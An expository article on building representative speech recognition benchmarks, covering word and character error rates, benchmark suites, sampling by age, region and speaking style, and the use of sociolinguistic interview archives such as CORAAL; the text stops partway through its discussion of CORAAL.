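# Designing representative benchmarks for speech models across speaking styles, ages and regional varieties

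## What a speech benchmark measures

A speech benchmark is a fixed collection of recordings with correct transcripts, which researchers use to score speech recognition systems and other models that take speech as input. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text, and people use it to caption videos, dictate documents, transcribe meetings and give instructions to phones. Healthcare, probation and police services are adopting it too, as Harrington, Wormald and Buckley note in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (2026). Such users can estimate how many errors to expect from the system by looking at its benchmark score, but only if the recordings resemble the speech they will feed into it.

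People talk differently when they read aloud, give a lecture or chat with a friend. Children have higher voices and less stable pronunciation than adults, and older adults may speak more quietly and slowly. Pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar also change from region to region. A representative benchmark covers this variation in proportions that its builders can justify.

The core of a benchmark is its test set, recordings that developers should use only for scoring, not for training. Each recording comes with a reference transcript, a human transcript that counts as correct. The system receives only the audio, and a scoring program compares its output with the reference. Before the comparison, most benchmarks run both texts through a text normaliser, which removes differences in spelling, case and punctuation so that "Colour" and "color" match.

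### Word error rate

The standard measure is the word error rate (WER), which is based on three kinds of error: substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word). For example, if a speaker says "the last bus to the harbour leaves at ten tonight" and the system outputs "the fast bus to harbour leaves at a ten tonight", the output contains one error of each kind. It substitutes "fast" for "last", deletes "the" before "harbour" and inserts "a" before "ten".

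| Reference | the | last | bus | to | the | harbour | leaves | at | – | ten | tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | the | fast | bus | to | – | harbour | leaves | at | a | ten | tonight |
| Error | | substitution | | | deletion | | | | insertion | | |

The program cannot compare the texts position by position, because one missing word would push every later word out of place. It searches instead for the alignment that needs the fewest changes. With S substitutions, D deletions, I insertions and N words in the reference transcript, the formula is

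WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here that gives (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. For a whole test set, researchers commonly divide the total number of errors in all recordings by the total number of reference words. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) defines the rate this way. Long recordings and talkative speakers then count for more. In *ASR4REAL* (2021), a comparison of ten systems, Riviere, Copet and Synnaeve instead calculated a rate for each speaker and reported the median.

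Word error rate (WER) counts all errors equally, whatever they do to the meaning. Harrington and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "I was at home". The outputs "He was at home", "I was home" and "I was not at home" each make one error on the four-word original, so each has a WER of 25%. In a police interview, the missing "at" would hardly matter, while the extra "not" could change the direction of an investigation.

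WER can also exceed 100%. A system that outputs nothing scores exactly 100%, since every reference word is a deletion. Insertions have no such ceiling. In the recordings that Harrington and colleagues studied, a system transcribed "summer's" as "some of us", which the standard count treats as one substitution and two insertions, three errors for a single spoken word. (They counted it as one error in their own analysis, to avoid inflating the total.)

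Word error rate (WER) can exceed 100% even across a whole test set. Riviere and colleagues tested a version of wav2vec 2.0, a speech model trained on audiobooks, on CORAAL, a collection of sociolinguistic interviews with African American speakers. The median WER was 109%, compared with about 2.5% on clean audiobook recordings. Much of the difference came from an add-on language model, which steers the output towards likely word sequences and had learned those sequences from books. Without it, the median fell to 55.6%.

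### Character error rate

Computing WER requires dividing a text into words. Chinese and Thai are written without spaces between words, so a program must first split the text, and different programs split it differently. For such languages researchers often use the character error rate (CER), which applies the same formula to characters. *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (Thennal D K, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Chinese sentence, "I know many Chinese people", written in simplified and in traditional script. Three of its eight characters differ, so the CER is 37.5%. The WER is 100%, because without spaces the whole sentence counts as one word.

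A related problem affects languages that build long words out of many parts. *Language Complexity and Speech Recognition Accuracy* (2024) cites a Tatar word that takes seven words to translate into English. One wrong ending makes the whole Tatar word an error, while a similar mistake in the English transcript might make only one of the seven words wrong.

Thennal D K and colleagues argue that CER should be the main measure for every language, or at least accompany WER. They asked 20 people per language to rate four systems' transcripts of 50 recordings, and checked how well each measure reproduced the human ranking. The rank correlation was 0.75 for CER and 0.70 for WER in English, 0.51 and 0.47 in Malayalam, and 0.46 and 0.41 in Arabic. CER's advantage is consistent but small, and the recordings were all read sentences. WER remains the usual measure for English and most other languages with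 spaces between words. The two rates are not interchangeable, because one wrong letter in a five-letter word counts as a whole word error in WER but as an error in only a fifth of the characters in CER.

### From single test sets to suites

Researchers long judged English speech systems on a few well-known test sets. One was Switchboard, a collection of early-1990s telephone conversations between strangers. The most widely used in recent years has been LibriSpeech, from 2015. According to OpenSLR, the site that distributes it, LibriSpeech contains about 1,000 hours of English from LibriVox, whose volunteers read copyright-free books aloud.

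LibriSpeech's makers ran an existing recogniser over all the audio, then put the speakers with lower error rates into a "clean" part and the rest into an "other" part (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Error rates on the clean part are therefore low partly because of how its speakers were selected. By 2020 the best WER on that part was 1.4%, which left little room to tell good systems apart.

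Accuracy on audiobooks was also a poor guide to accuracy on other speech. Among the ten systems that Riviere and colleagues compared, Google's commercial system had the highest median WER on the clean part of LibriSpeech, 6.9%, but the lowest on Buckeye, a set of recorded conversations, at 21.9%. The system with the lowest WER on LibriSpeech, 2.15%, reached 34.5% on Buckeye, so a buyer who relied on LibriSpeech would have chosen a less accurate system for transcribing conversations.

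In *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues at Google (2021) listed what a better benchmark would need. They pointed out that hardly anyone needs a machine to transcribe an audiobook, because the text already exists. They wanted benchmarks to cover the real uses of speech recognition, which they called "horizontals", such as dictation, voice search, voicemail, meetings, podcasts and films. "Verticals" are technical difficulties that cut across these uses, such as specialist terms, fast speech, background noise and unusual audio formats.

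They also wanted measures besides overall WER. Their example is a voicemail system with a WER of 3% that gets every phone number wrong. Most users would prefer one with a WER of 3.5% that gets nearly all the numbers right. A slightly less accurate system may also be the better choice if it responds in half the time.

Aksënova and colleagues ask that benchmarks record speaker attributes such as accent, age and gender, so that developers can calculate error rates for each group and weight them by the group's share of the real population. In their hypothetical example, three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of users. One system has error rates of 6.5%, 13.9% and 19.3% for these groups, and another has 8.9%, 11.4% and 12.4%. Both systems have a weighted average of 10%, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups is 12.8 percentage points for the first system and 3.5 for the second.

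*ESB* (End-to-end Speech Benchmark; Gandhi, von Platen and Rush, 2022) carried out as much of this programme as existing data allowed. It combined eight English datasets: LibriSpeech, Wikipedia sentences read by volunteers, speeches in the European Parliament, TED talks, a mixture of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos, two sets of company earnings calls, and meetings. Developers had to apply the same method to every dataset, without dataset-specific preparation. The overall score was the unweighted mean of the eight results.

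Gandhi and colleagues found that LibriSpeech results did not track the overall score. Of two systems built on the same wav2vec 2.0 base, the one with the lower WER on clean audiobooks (2.4% against 2.8%) had the higher WER overall (17.1% against 13.7%). Part of the overall gap arose because ESB counted wrong punctuation and capitalisation as errors. After full text normalisation, the overall WERs were 11.6% and 10.3%, a smaller gap in the same direction. Suites have since grown. As of March 2026, *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems on 12 datasets.

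### How the choice of recordings decides the score

According to Harrington and colleagues' reading of that leaderboard, the best current systems make errors in about 2% of words on read English and 5 to 12% on spontaneous English. Error rates are higher on harder recordings. Jurafsky and Martin give a rate of 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones, a result from 2023 or 2024.

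Other languages show larger differences. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) contains 690 hours of mostly spontaneous speech from online videos, with human transcripts. It has separate parts for 14 languages and Arabic-speaking regions, six Chinese dialects, six English accents, twelve specialist subjects, and the speech of children and older adults. One system's character error rate on it ranges from 1.44% on Chinese talk about finance to 43.2% on the Gan dialect.

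Tu and colleagues ran many of the same systems on two older multilingual test sets of read speech, FLEURS and Common Voice. For FLEURS, native speakers read translated sentences from Wikipedia. For Common Voice, volunteers record themselves reading short texts, and other volunteers check the recordings. The table gives the lowest error rate (%) that any system achieved on each set. Korean and Japanese figures are CER, and the others are WER.

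| Language | FLEURS (read) | Common Voice (read) | GigaSpeechBench (spontaneous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 2.94 | 3.87 | 14.87 |
| Vietnamese | 2.71 | 7.00 | 9.63 |
| Thai | 5.88 | 1.50 | 10.76 |
| Malay | 3.88 | – | 25.20 |
| Korean | 3.78 | 4.48 | 9.92 |
| Japanese | 2.41 | 18.84 | 25.44 |

The lowest error rates in a table row often belong to different systems. FunASR-Realtime did best on GigaSpeechBench in Indonesian and Korean, but Tu and colleagues list no FLEURS result for it. The gap between the benchmarks is larger when the same system is compared on both. ElevenLabs Scribe v2, which had the lowest FLEURS error rates in both languages, rose from 2.94% on FLEURS to 22.91% on GigaSpeechBench in Indonesian, and from 3.78% to 11.81% in Korean. In Thai, GPT-4o Transcribe had the lowest WER on FLEURS, 5.88%, and the highest on GigaSpeechBench, 48.78%.

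These numbers do not isolate the effect of spontaneous speech, because the sets differ in too many other ways. The GigaSpeechBench recordings contain background noise, distant microphones and occasional overlapping voices. Their vocabulary is that of online video, while FLEURS uses sentences from an encyclopedia. Models may also do better on the older sets because the text is familiar. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), a benchmark of customer-service conversations, warns that systems built on large language models may have seen the sentences of LibriSpeech, Common Voice and FLEURS during training. Tu and colleagues used mainly videos from the past year to reduce that risk in their own set.

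The Japanese row gives the clearest reason not to rely on a single explanation. FLEURS and Common Voice are both read speech, yet their lowest CERs are 2.41% and 18.84%. That difference is more than twice the difference between Common Voice and spontaneous speech. *ESB* also found Common Voice harder than some spontaneous sets in English, and attributed this to the dataset's wide variety of speakers and recording quality. *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (2026) reports that one model's WER on read speech was 14% on a version of Common Voice that matched its training data, 32.5% on a later version and 35.4% on FLEURS.

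Some of the measured errors may come from the scoring. *Voice of India* (2026), a benchmark of unscripted telephone conversations in Indian languages, agrees with *GigaSpeechBench* that public test sets can make systems look better than they are in real use. It also found that WER exaggerates errors when a word has several accepted spellings but the reference transcript allows only one. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their text normalisation for less-studied languages needs more work by native-speaking experts, so their high error rates could include some of these spelling differences.

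To measure the effect of one factor, a benchmark builder has to hold the others constant. Riviere and colleagues did this in part for accent, using the ALLSSTAR collection, in which people with different native languages read the same English text, so vocabulary and grammar could not affect the comparison. A similar test of speaking style would need the same people to read aloud and hold a conversation in the same room and on the same microphone.

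## Deciding whose speech the score should represent

Before collecting recordings, the builder of a benchmark has to choose its target population, meaning the speakers and situations whose speech the score should represent. This could be "spoken Dutch" or something narrower, such as "questions that Flemish adults ask a banking app". *Recognizing Every Voice* (2025) used a narrow target population, rural women in India who speak Bhojpuri. Its test set contains 72 minutes of speech from 51 speakers.

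Linguists met this problem earlier, when they began to build corpora, the collections of text and speech on which they base dictionaries and grammars. The best-known discussion, Biber's *Representativeness in corpus design* (1993), puts defining the population ahead of choosing the sample size in its opening section, reprinted in the textbook chapter *Unit 11 Corpus representativeness and balance*. The definition has to state the population's boundaries and the categories inside them. Without it, nobody can judge whether a sample is representative, because there is nothing to compare the sample with.

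Survey statisticians draw a sample from a sampling frame, a list of the population's members. Such lists exist for printed books, and the compilers of the LOB corpus, a sample of British English printed in 1961, used the national bibliography. No such list exists for conversations, although censuses and customer registers list people.

In practice, benchmarks often sample whoever the recruiters can reach. *Voice of India* recruited through an online community with millions of users, so people without a phone or an internet connection had little chance of taking part. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) has 57 speakers, of whom 79% are aged 18 to 30 and 54% have a background in engineering or technology. A score on this dataset is better evidence about young people with technical backgrounds than about Nepali speakers of English in general.

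A larger sample does not correct a skewed sampling frame. *VAANI* (2026) contains speech from 158,441 people across India, but about 61% of them are aged 20 to 30, and only 0.15%, or roughly 240 people, are over 70.

### People, hours or requests

A builder also has to decide what to count. Atkins, Clear and Ostler, in a 1992 paper that *Unit 11 Corpus representativeness and balance* also reprints, pointed out that language has no obvious unit for sampling. A speech benchmark can count people, hours of speech or requests to a product, and the choice changes its contents. Take an invented town of 1,000 people who differ in how much they talk and how often they use a voice assistant:

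| Age band | People | Hours of speech a day | Requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 200 (20%) | 400 (16%) | 1,200 (48%) |
| Adults | 600 (60%) | 1,800 (72%) | 1,200 (48%) |
| Older adults | 200 (20%) | 300 (12%) | 100 (4%) |

Suppose a system has a word error rate of 20% for children, 8% for adults and 12% for older adults. Its average error rate is 11.2% if the groups are weighted by number of people, 10.4% if weighted by hours, and 13.9% if weighted by number of requests.

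Counting people suits a public service that has to work for every citizen, and a census supplies the proportions. Counting hours of speech suits captioning or the transcription of archives, and it gives people who talk for a living more weight than quiet ones. Counting requests suits a company with one product, which can take the proportions from its usage records. However, people whom the system often misunderstands may stop using it, and their requests then disappear from those records.

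The unit also affects what kind of speech the benchmark contains. Aksënova and colleagues note that spoken searches tend to be short and contain many names of places and businesses. Short recordings give a system little context. On *Voice of India*, Amazon's system had an error rate of 10.45% on segments longer than five seconds and 18.74% on segments shorter than two seconds.

Hours of speech can mean hours spoken or hours heard. Private conversation dominates the hours spoken, but a few broadcasters have enormous weight in the hours heard, because a newsreader who speaks for half an hour may reach a million people. The British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection, was designed to include both kinds of speech. As Váradi describes in *Corpus Linguistics*, 124 adults recorded their own conversations for up to a week, which produced about four million words. Slightly more than half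 of the spoken part came from other settings, such as lectures, legal proceedings and broadcast interviews, which the volunteers' recordings would have missed.

### Four aims behind one word

Even with a population and a unit fixed, "representative" can mean several things. Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022) found that corpus linguists use the word in ten senses, some of which conflict. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) quotes the makers of a crop-mapping dataset who call its imbalance representative because the region's fields are just as unbalanced. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) reports that other researchers instead use the word to mean equal numbers from every group. For a speech benchmark, four aims matter most.

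**Mirroring the population** means including each group in proportion to its size. The idea goes back to the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær, who argued around 1900 that a well-chosen sample could serve as a "miniature population", as *Sample representation in the social sciences* recounts. The score then estimates the error rate across the whole population, but the benchmark contains little data on small groups. In the invented town, a benchmark of 100 requests would include four from older adults, too few to show how well the system serves them.

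**Representing groups equally** solves that problem. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* has 10 to 16 speakers for each of 14 English accents, so it can compare accents using similar numbers of speakers. The average over all 14 describes an imaginary population in which every accent is equally common. For the system in the invented town, equal representation gives an average of 13.3%. Balancing one attribute does not balance the others. In the AppTek dataset, 49% of speakers are aged 18 to 30 and only 15% are over 50.

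**Covering every group at least once** requires only one or two speakers per group. This can expose a complete breakdown, such as output in the wrong language, but it cannot establish the group's error rate, because one unusually clear or unclear speaker would change the measured rate. A good score means only that the model did not break down completely on the speakers recorded.

**Seeking out hard cases** means choosing recordings because systems are likely to fail on them. This helps distinguish between strong systems and find their weaknesses. The score will usually be worse than in ordinary use, and nobody can calculate the difference from the score alone.

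One benchmark can mix these aims. *Voice of India* mirrors the population by region, dividing the country into 139 clusters and setting the amount of speech from each according to its share of the 2011 census. The amounts are much more even across languages. Tamil has 53.4 hours and Hindi 46.9, although Hindi has several times as many speakers. Within each quota, the benchmark favours segments with rare words. A word that occurred up to 100 times in the data received a weight of 50, and one that occurred more than 1,000 times received a weight of 0.5. Segments with the highest average weight had priority. This gives the test a richer vocabulary, but its overall error rate no longer predicts the error rate on an ordinary Indian telephone conversation.

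In corpus linguistics, the textbook chapter *Unit 2 Representativeness, balance and sampling* recommends selecting material by external criteria, such as who is speaking and where, because selecting by words fixes in advance what the corpus should reveal. Selecting benchmark recordings by how badly an existing recogniser does on them has the same problem.

### The dispute over proportions

Biber argued that a corpus should include the full range of variation in a language, regardless of how often people use each variety. He estimated that a corpus proportional to what people say and write would be about 90% conversation, and that the remaining 10% would contain most of the kinds of language linguists want to study. He added that books, newspapers and news broadcasts have more influence than their small share suggests.

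Váradi objected that "importance" has no measure, so it lets compilers include whatever they value. He also objected to giving "representative" a new meaning when statisticians and the public already understand it as "in proportion". But he conceded that proportions by type of text are unknowable. Humorous writing fills 1.8% of the Brown corpus, the American model for LOB, but nobody knows whether it made up 1.8% of American writing. Finding out would require the sample that the compilers were trying to draw. Váradi proposed sampling people instead, because the census records their age, sex and schooling. He cited the 124 volunteers of the British National Corpus as an example, though its makers aimed for equal numbers in each age group and social class rather than numbers in proportion to the population.

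A benchmark builder can avoid part of this dispute by weighting the groups' error rates afterwards, as Aksënova and colleagues propose. If non-native speakers supply 2% of the recordings but 15% of real use, their error rate gets 15% of the weight. The builder can therefore record for coverage, or record equal amounts from each group, and still report an average that reflects real use, provided that each group has enough speakers.

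Váradi's difficulty remains for speaking styles, because a census gives the number of older people in a region but not the share of their speech that consists of lectures. Builders have to estimate such shares from usage records or surveys, or state that the shares are guesses. *Recent trends in corpus design and reporting* found that many corpus builders do not report how they sampled, including for new corpora.

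### From population to grid

To make sure that small groups appear, statisticians divide the population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. Speech collectors rarely have a list to draw from, so they instead set a quota, or target number of speakers, for each group. Recruiters fill it with people who are available and willing. *Using a model-aided sampling paradigm instead of a traditional sampling paradigm* (Berzofsky, Welch and colleagues, 2008) compared the two approaches for a national survey of workplaces and found quotas more efficient at controlling the sample sizes of many rare subgroups. But volunteers may differ from people who decline, so shy speakers, for instance, may be missing from every quota.

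Quotas can apply to each attribute separately or to combinations of attributes. Suppose a builder wants 100 speakers, half from the city and half from the country, with equal numbers of younger and older adults. With separate quotas, recruiters could meet every target with 50 younger adults from the city and 50 older adults from the country. Nobody could tell whether a difference in error rates came from age or from region. Full crossing prevents this by requiring 25 speakers for each of the four combinations.

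Demographic traits can be confounded in real benchmarks. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) discusses Fair-speech, an English benchmark whose makers reported a WER twice as high for men as for women. They explained the gap by citing earlier findings that systems recognise men less well. But the men in the dataset were far more likely than the women to be African American, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

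Crossing can also reveal effects that separate averages hide. Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested a Dutch system on recordings from four regions of the Netherlands and from Flanders. These are the numbers of native speakers in each combination:

| Age band | West | Transitional | North | South | Flanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children (7–11) | 0 | 29 | 22 | 20 | 42 |
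| Teenagers (12–16) | 20 | 4 | 20 | 19 | 43 |
| Older adults (65+) | 18 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 37 |

On read speech, the gap in error rate between the best and worst Dutch region was about 6 percentage points among teenagers and 19 among older adults. Feng and colleagues concluded that older people typically have stronger regional accents. These comparisons are fragile because some of the groups are small. The highest teenage error rate comes from a group of four speakers, and without it the teenage gap would shrink to 2.5 points. The highest rate among older adults comes from 16 people in the South. Herron and colleagues criticise this work for drawing some conclusions from so few speakers.

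Full crossing quickly becomes expensive because the numbers of categories multiply. Suppose a country wants a national benchmark that covers five speaking styles, three age bands and four regions. The styles are read, broadcast, lecture, conversation and sociolinguistic interview, a long informal interview that linguists use to record everyday speech. Separate quotas would need only 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 targets. Full crossing would produce 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 cells, each a combination of one style, one age band and one region.

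Children rarely speak in broadcasts and lectures, so the builders drop those two styles for children in all four regions. That removes 8 cells and leaves 52. Each cell gets 20 speakers who appear in no other cell. The number of speakers depends on how precisely the builders need to know each cell's error rate.

| Style | Cells for children | Cells for adults | Cells for older adults | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
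| Read | 4 | 4 | 4 | 240 |
| Broadcast | – | 4 | 4 | 160 |
| Lecture | – | 4 | 4 | 160 |
| Conversation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 240 |
| Sociolinguistic interview | 4 | 4 | 4 | 240 |
| Total | 12 | 20 | 20 | 1,040 |

With 10 minutes from each speaker, the benchmark contains 10,400 minutes, or about 173 hours.

The empty cell in the Dutch data is a gap in the sample, because many children live in the west of the Netherlands. Dropping the eight cells for child lecturers instead narrows the target population, and the builders should say so when they define that population.

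The grid gives every cell the same number of speakers, so each region has 260, whether it is home to half the country or a twentieth of it. Children make up 23% of the speakers because of the number of cells they occupy, not their share of the population. To predict a model's score for the whole country, the builders therefore need to weight each cell by its share of the population instead of taking a plain average.

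### What to add to the grid

The grid omits gender, first language, disability and type of microphone. Adding gender as a fourth attribute with two categories would double it to 104 cells, 2,080 speakers and about 347 hours. Splitting first language into native and non-native would double it again. Herron and colleagues note that finer groups make the conclusions more precise but leave fewer speakers in each group to support them.

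Not every attribute needs to be fully crossed with the others. For gender, the builders can recruit 10 women and 10 men for each cell. They can then compare 520 women with 520 men across the whole benchmark, but 10 of each is too few for a reliable comparison within one cell. On the read Dutch recordings, the WER for native speakers was 24.4% for women and girls and 28.1% for men and boys.

There is a stronger case for sampling by first language. In the same test, the average WER was 26.1% for native speakers and 55.9% for non-native speakers. If non-native speakers belong to the target population, a benchmark that omits them will greatly overstate the system's accuracy. The builders could record them as a separate part with its own quotas, which would cost far less than doubling all 52 cells. Splitting that part by proficiency may add little. Among non-native adults, Feng and colleagues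 found nearly the same WER on read speech at three levels of Dutch, although two of the levels had only about ten speakers each.

A single "disability" category would combine people whose speech has little in common, such as those with a stammer, Parkinson's disease or hearing loss, and its average score might describe none of them. Separate test sets for particular conditions are more informative. Builders should still record the relevant conditions of speakers in the main grid, if those speakers agree. Herron and colleagues imagine a dataset in which 1 in 20 men but 1 in 100 women has Parkinson's disease. A researcher who did not know this could mistake an effect of the disease for an effect of gender.

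Microphones are easier to add, since two devices can record the same person at once. Recording quality has a large effect. On *Voice of India*, ElevenLabs' system had an error rate of 15.3% on the quarter of recordings with the best sound and 25.2% on the quarter with the worst. Whether to equalise quality between groups depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Using identical equipment isolates the effect of the voice, but if poorer speakers use worse phones, the score will leave out a disadvantage they would face in daily use.

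Builders should generally give an attribute its own cells if error rates are likely to vary with it, the target population contains enough people in each category, and speakers can report it reliably. They should start from the users rather than from existing labels. Aksënova and colleagues warn that if a dataset labels four accents and the users have six, an analysis of the four will not reveal the gap.

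Voices change little in middle age, so Herron and colleagues suggest treating middle-aged speakers as one group. The speakers' exact ages are still worth recording as a check on the sample. If scores differed greatly between speakers in their late thirties and late forties, for example, that would suggest the two groups differ in something else, such as region or recording quality.

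## Choosing speaking styles, from read speech to sociolinguistic interviews

The five speaking styles in the invented national benchmark differ in how much speakers prepare their words and whom they are talking to. People reading aloud usually finish every sentence and pronounce most words in full, while people speaking spontaneously hesitate, start again, drop sounds and compete for a turn.

| Style | Preparation | Typical sources | What it hardly tests |
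|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Fixed text | LibriSpeech, Common Voice, FLEURS | Hesitation, blurred sounds, overlap |
| Broadcast | From full script to live debate | Radio and television archives | Private talk, untrained speakers |
| Lecture | Planned content, often rehearsed | TED-LIUM (TED talks), VoxPopuli (European Parliament) | Turn-taking, everyday vocabulary |
| Conversation | None | AMI (meetings), telephone calls | Long uninterrupted speech, formal vocabulary |
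| Sociolinguistic interview | None, but an interviewer steers the topics | CORAAL (African American speakers) | Commands, technical terms, fast exchanges |

### Read speech

Read speech takes the least work to collect, because benchmark builders already have the text and only need to check that the speaker followed it. It also gives them the most control over what speakers say. For example, the prompts in *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* cover the sounds of English systematically, which a few minutes of free conversation would not do.

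Read-speech collections grow large because volunteers can record sentences at home. *Everyone deserves their voice to be heard* (Raes, Lensink and Pechenizkiy, 2024) used a Dutch edition of Common Voice with 86,798 clips, 71,097 of them labelled with the speaker's age, gender or accent. The largest version of Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, had a word error rate of about 7% on this dataset.

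A read test set contains almost no fillers, false starts or overlapping voices, and it may favour the wrong systems. According to *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, read sentences give an advantage to systems with strong language models, which can guess the likely wording of a written text when the sound is unclear. Such guessing helps less when a speaker abandons a sentence halfway.

### Broadcast speech

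Broadcast speech ranges from scripted news to arguments on talk shows. Raes and colleagues also tested Whisper on almost 37 hours from the Dutch public broadcaster, taken from 62 television and four radio programmes, including political debates, comedy and children's programmes. A set like this is useful for testing automatic subtitles, but a model's score on it depends on the mix of programmes.

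A few professionals do much of the talking in broadcast speech. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019), in *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*, analysed about 100 hours of French radio and television. They classed a speaker as an anchor if that person had more than 1% of both the turns and the speaking time in a show. The 95 anchors made up less than 4% of the speakers but produced 36% of the speech. On a separate 70-hour test set, the average WER was 30.8% for anchors and 42.2% for occasional speakers.

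The system was an older type trained only on prepared speech, so the gap may be smaller today. But broadcasting concentrates airtime on a few trained speakers, so a benchmark builder who samples hours at random will collect a great deal of speech from them. Limiting the minutes from each speaker prevents this.

Weilinghoff (2025), in *Transcribing Diverse Voices*, ran Whisper on 120 recordings of Nigerian and Scottish English from 12 kinds of speech. After allowing for sound quality, number of speakers and gender, the error rate was significantly higher on broadcast news than on broadcast discussions, so news is not always the easiest kind of broadcast speech to transcribe. The measured factors explained 65% of the variation in error rates, and adding the identity of the recording raised this to 96%. Because each kind of speech had only about five recordings per country, one recording that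 is hard to transcribe can be mistaken for an effect of style.

### Lectures and speeches

Lecturers plan what they will say but usually not every word. They speak alone for many minutes, use longer sentences than in conversation, and repeat technical terms. The best-known English source is TED-LIUM, a corpus of TED talks. Its test set lasts three hours, enough for about a dozen 15-minute talks. Srivastav and colleagues label both this test set and the five-hour VoxPopuli test set "oratory".

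TED speakers rehearse and use a good microphone, so their talks are a poor substitute for ordinary teaching, in which students interrupt and the teacher may turn away to write on the board. In Weilinghoff's analysis, Whisper made significantly more errors on school lessons and unscripted speeches than on broadcast discussions. A benchmark for university captioning should therefore include ordinary lectures recorded in classrooms.

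### Conversation

Conversation contains many disfluencies, such as fillers ("um"), repetitions and words that the speaker breaks off. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, Wormald and Harrington (2026) examined which of these cause recognition errors. They tested CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper designed to transcribe hesitations as well as words, on five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. The men had talked in a quiet room with microphones around their necks.

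It transcribed 93% of the fillers correctly. Repeated or broken-off phrases were harder, at 73 to 78%, and repeated or broken-off words were hardest, at 30 to 56%. The man with the most disfluencies had an average number of errors, because most of his were fillers. (Whether a missing filler counts as an error at all depends on the scoring rules.)

Speed alone did not explain the errors either. The two men with the most errors were the only ones who spoke faster than six syllables a second, but the man with the fewest was nearly as fast, at 5.7. He articulated very precisely and had an error rate of 3.1%, while the man with the most errors blurred or dropped many sounds and had a rate of 32.4%. That is a tenfold difference within one speaking style and one narrow social group, although nine of the 13 speakers had rates between 6% and 8.5%. A sample this small cannot establish general rules.

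Very slow speech is difficult too. Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026) found the lowest error rates at 8 to 12 characters a second in *Vimarsha*, a 100-hour benchmark of 22 Indian languages. Below two characters a second, even the best system had an error rate of 67.4%, probably because such recordings contain long pauses.

Many conversational test sets leave out overlapping speech. Wormald and Harrington edited their samples so that only one voice remained. In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, each speaker has a separate audio channel, so a system never has to separate overlapping voices. Those choices suit a call centre that records each end of the line separately, but not a meeting recorded with one microphone on the table. AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, is closer to that setting.

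### The sociolinguistic interview

Sociolinguists study how speech varies with age, class, place and situation. They are particularly interested in the vernacular, the way people talk when they pay least attention to their speech, and developed the sociolinguistic interview to record it.

People speak more carefully in an interview. William Labov, who founded much of the field, faced this problem in New York in the 1960s. In *The Isolation of Contextual Styles*, he explained that comparing many speakers requires structured interviews, which produce careful speech. A linguist could listen to casual speech in bars, on the subway or at the beach, but would hear only people who go to those places, or who talk loudly enough for strangers to overhear. Linguists want to know how people talk when nobody is observing them, but can only find out by observing, a conflict Labov called the observer's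 paradox.

Sociolinguists reduce the effect by getting people to forget the recorder. In *The Sociolinguistic Interview*, Tagliamonte (2025) describes an interviewer who aims for at least an hour of speech and prepares groups of questions on subjects such as school, family and childhood games. Each group moves from general questions to personal ones, and the interviewer drops a subject if the person shows no interest. The best questions prompt stories about the speaker's own life, because people absorbed in a memory think less about their pronunciation.

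Labov asked people whether they had ever been in danger of dying. Many later projects dropped this question as inappropriate. Local questions can work as well. Tagliamonte asked students in York about the ducks on their campus and people in Northern Ontario about encounters with bears. Questions about politics or work tend to bring out formal speech. Interviewers ask about language last, because such questions draw attention to how the person is talking.

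None of this removes the paradox. The textbook chapter *Data-collection methods* follows Labov in recommending several kinds of data with different weaknesses. Cukor-Avila (2022), in *Is the sociolinguistic interview a useful tool for gathering data*, adds that the term "sociolinguistic interview" covers a wide range of methods, and that many papers say only that they used "sociolinguistic interviews". Benchmark builders who use archive recordings should therefore find out who asked the questions, what they asked and how well they knew the speaker.

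### Who is in the archives

Archives of sociolinguistic interviews are valuable to a benchmark because researchers sought out particular people to record. Audiobook readers volunteer, TED invites its speakers, and broadcasters choose their guests. Dialect researchers visit people who may never appear in those sources, such as a retired labourer in a small town.

CORAAL, the Corpus of Regional African American Language, is a rare collection of sociolinguistic interviews that anyone can download. It contains more than 220 interviews with people born between 1888 and 2005, according to ORAAL, the website that hosts it. Its main part consists of two rounds of interviews from Washington, DC, one from about 1968 and the other from about 2016. Smaller parts come from a rural community in North Carolina and from Rochester, Atlanta and Detroit.

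Kendall and Farrington, who manage the corpus, describe its design in *The Open Handbook of Linguistic Data Management* (2022). For each round in Washington, they wanted two men and two women for every combination of four age groups and three social classes, or 48 speakers in all. For the 2016 round, a fieldworker with local connections found participants through friends of friends. The earlier round relies on old tapes from a study that concentrated on teenagers, and 38 of its 68 speakers are aged 12 to 19. Four of the 24 combinations of age, class and gender have no speakers.

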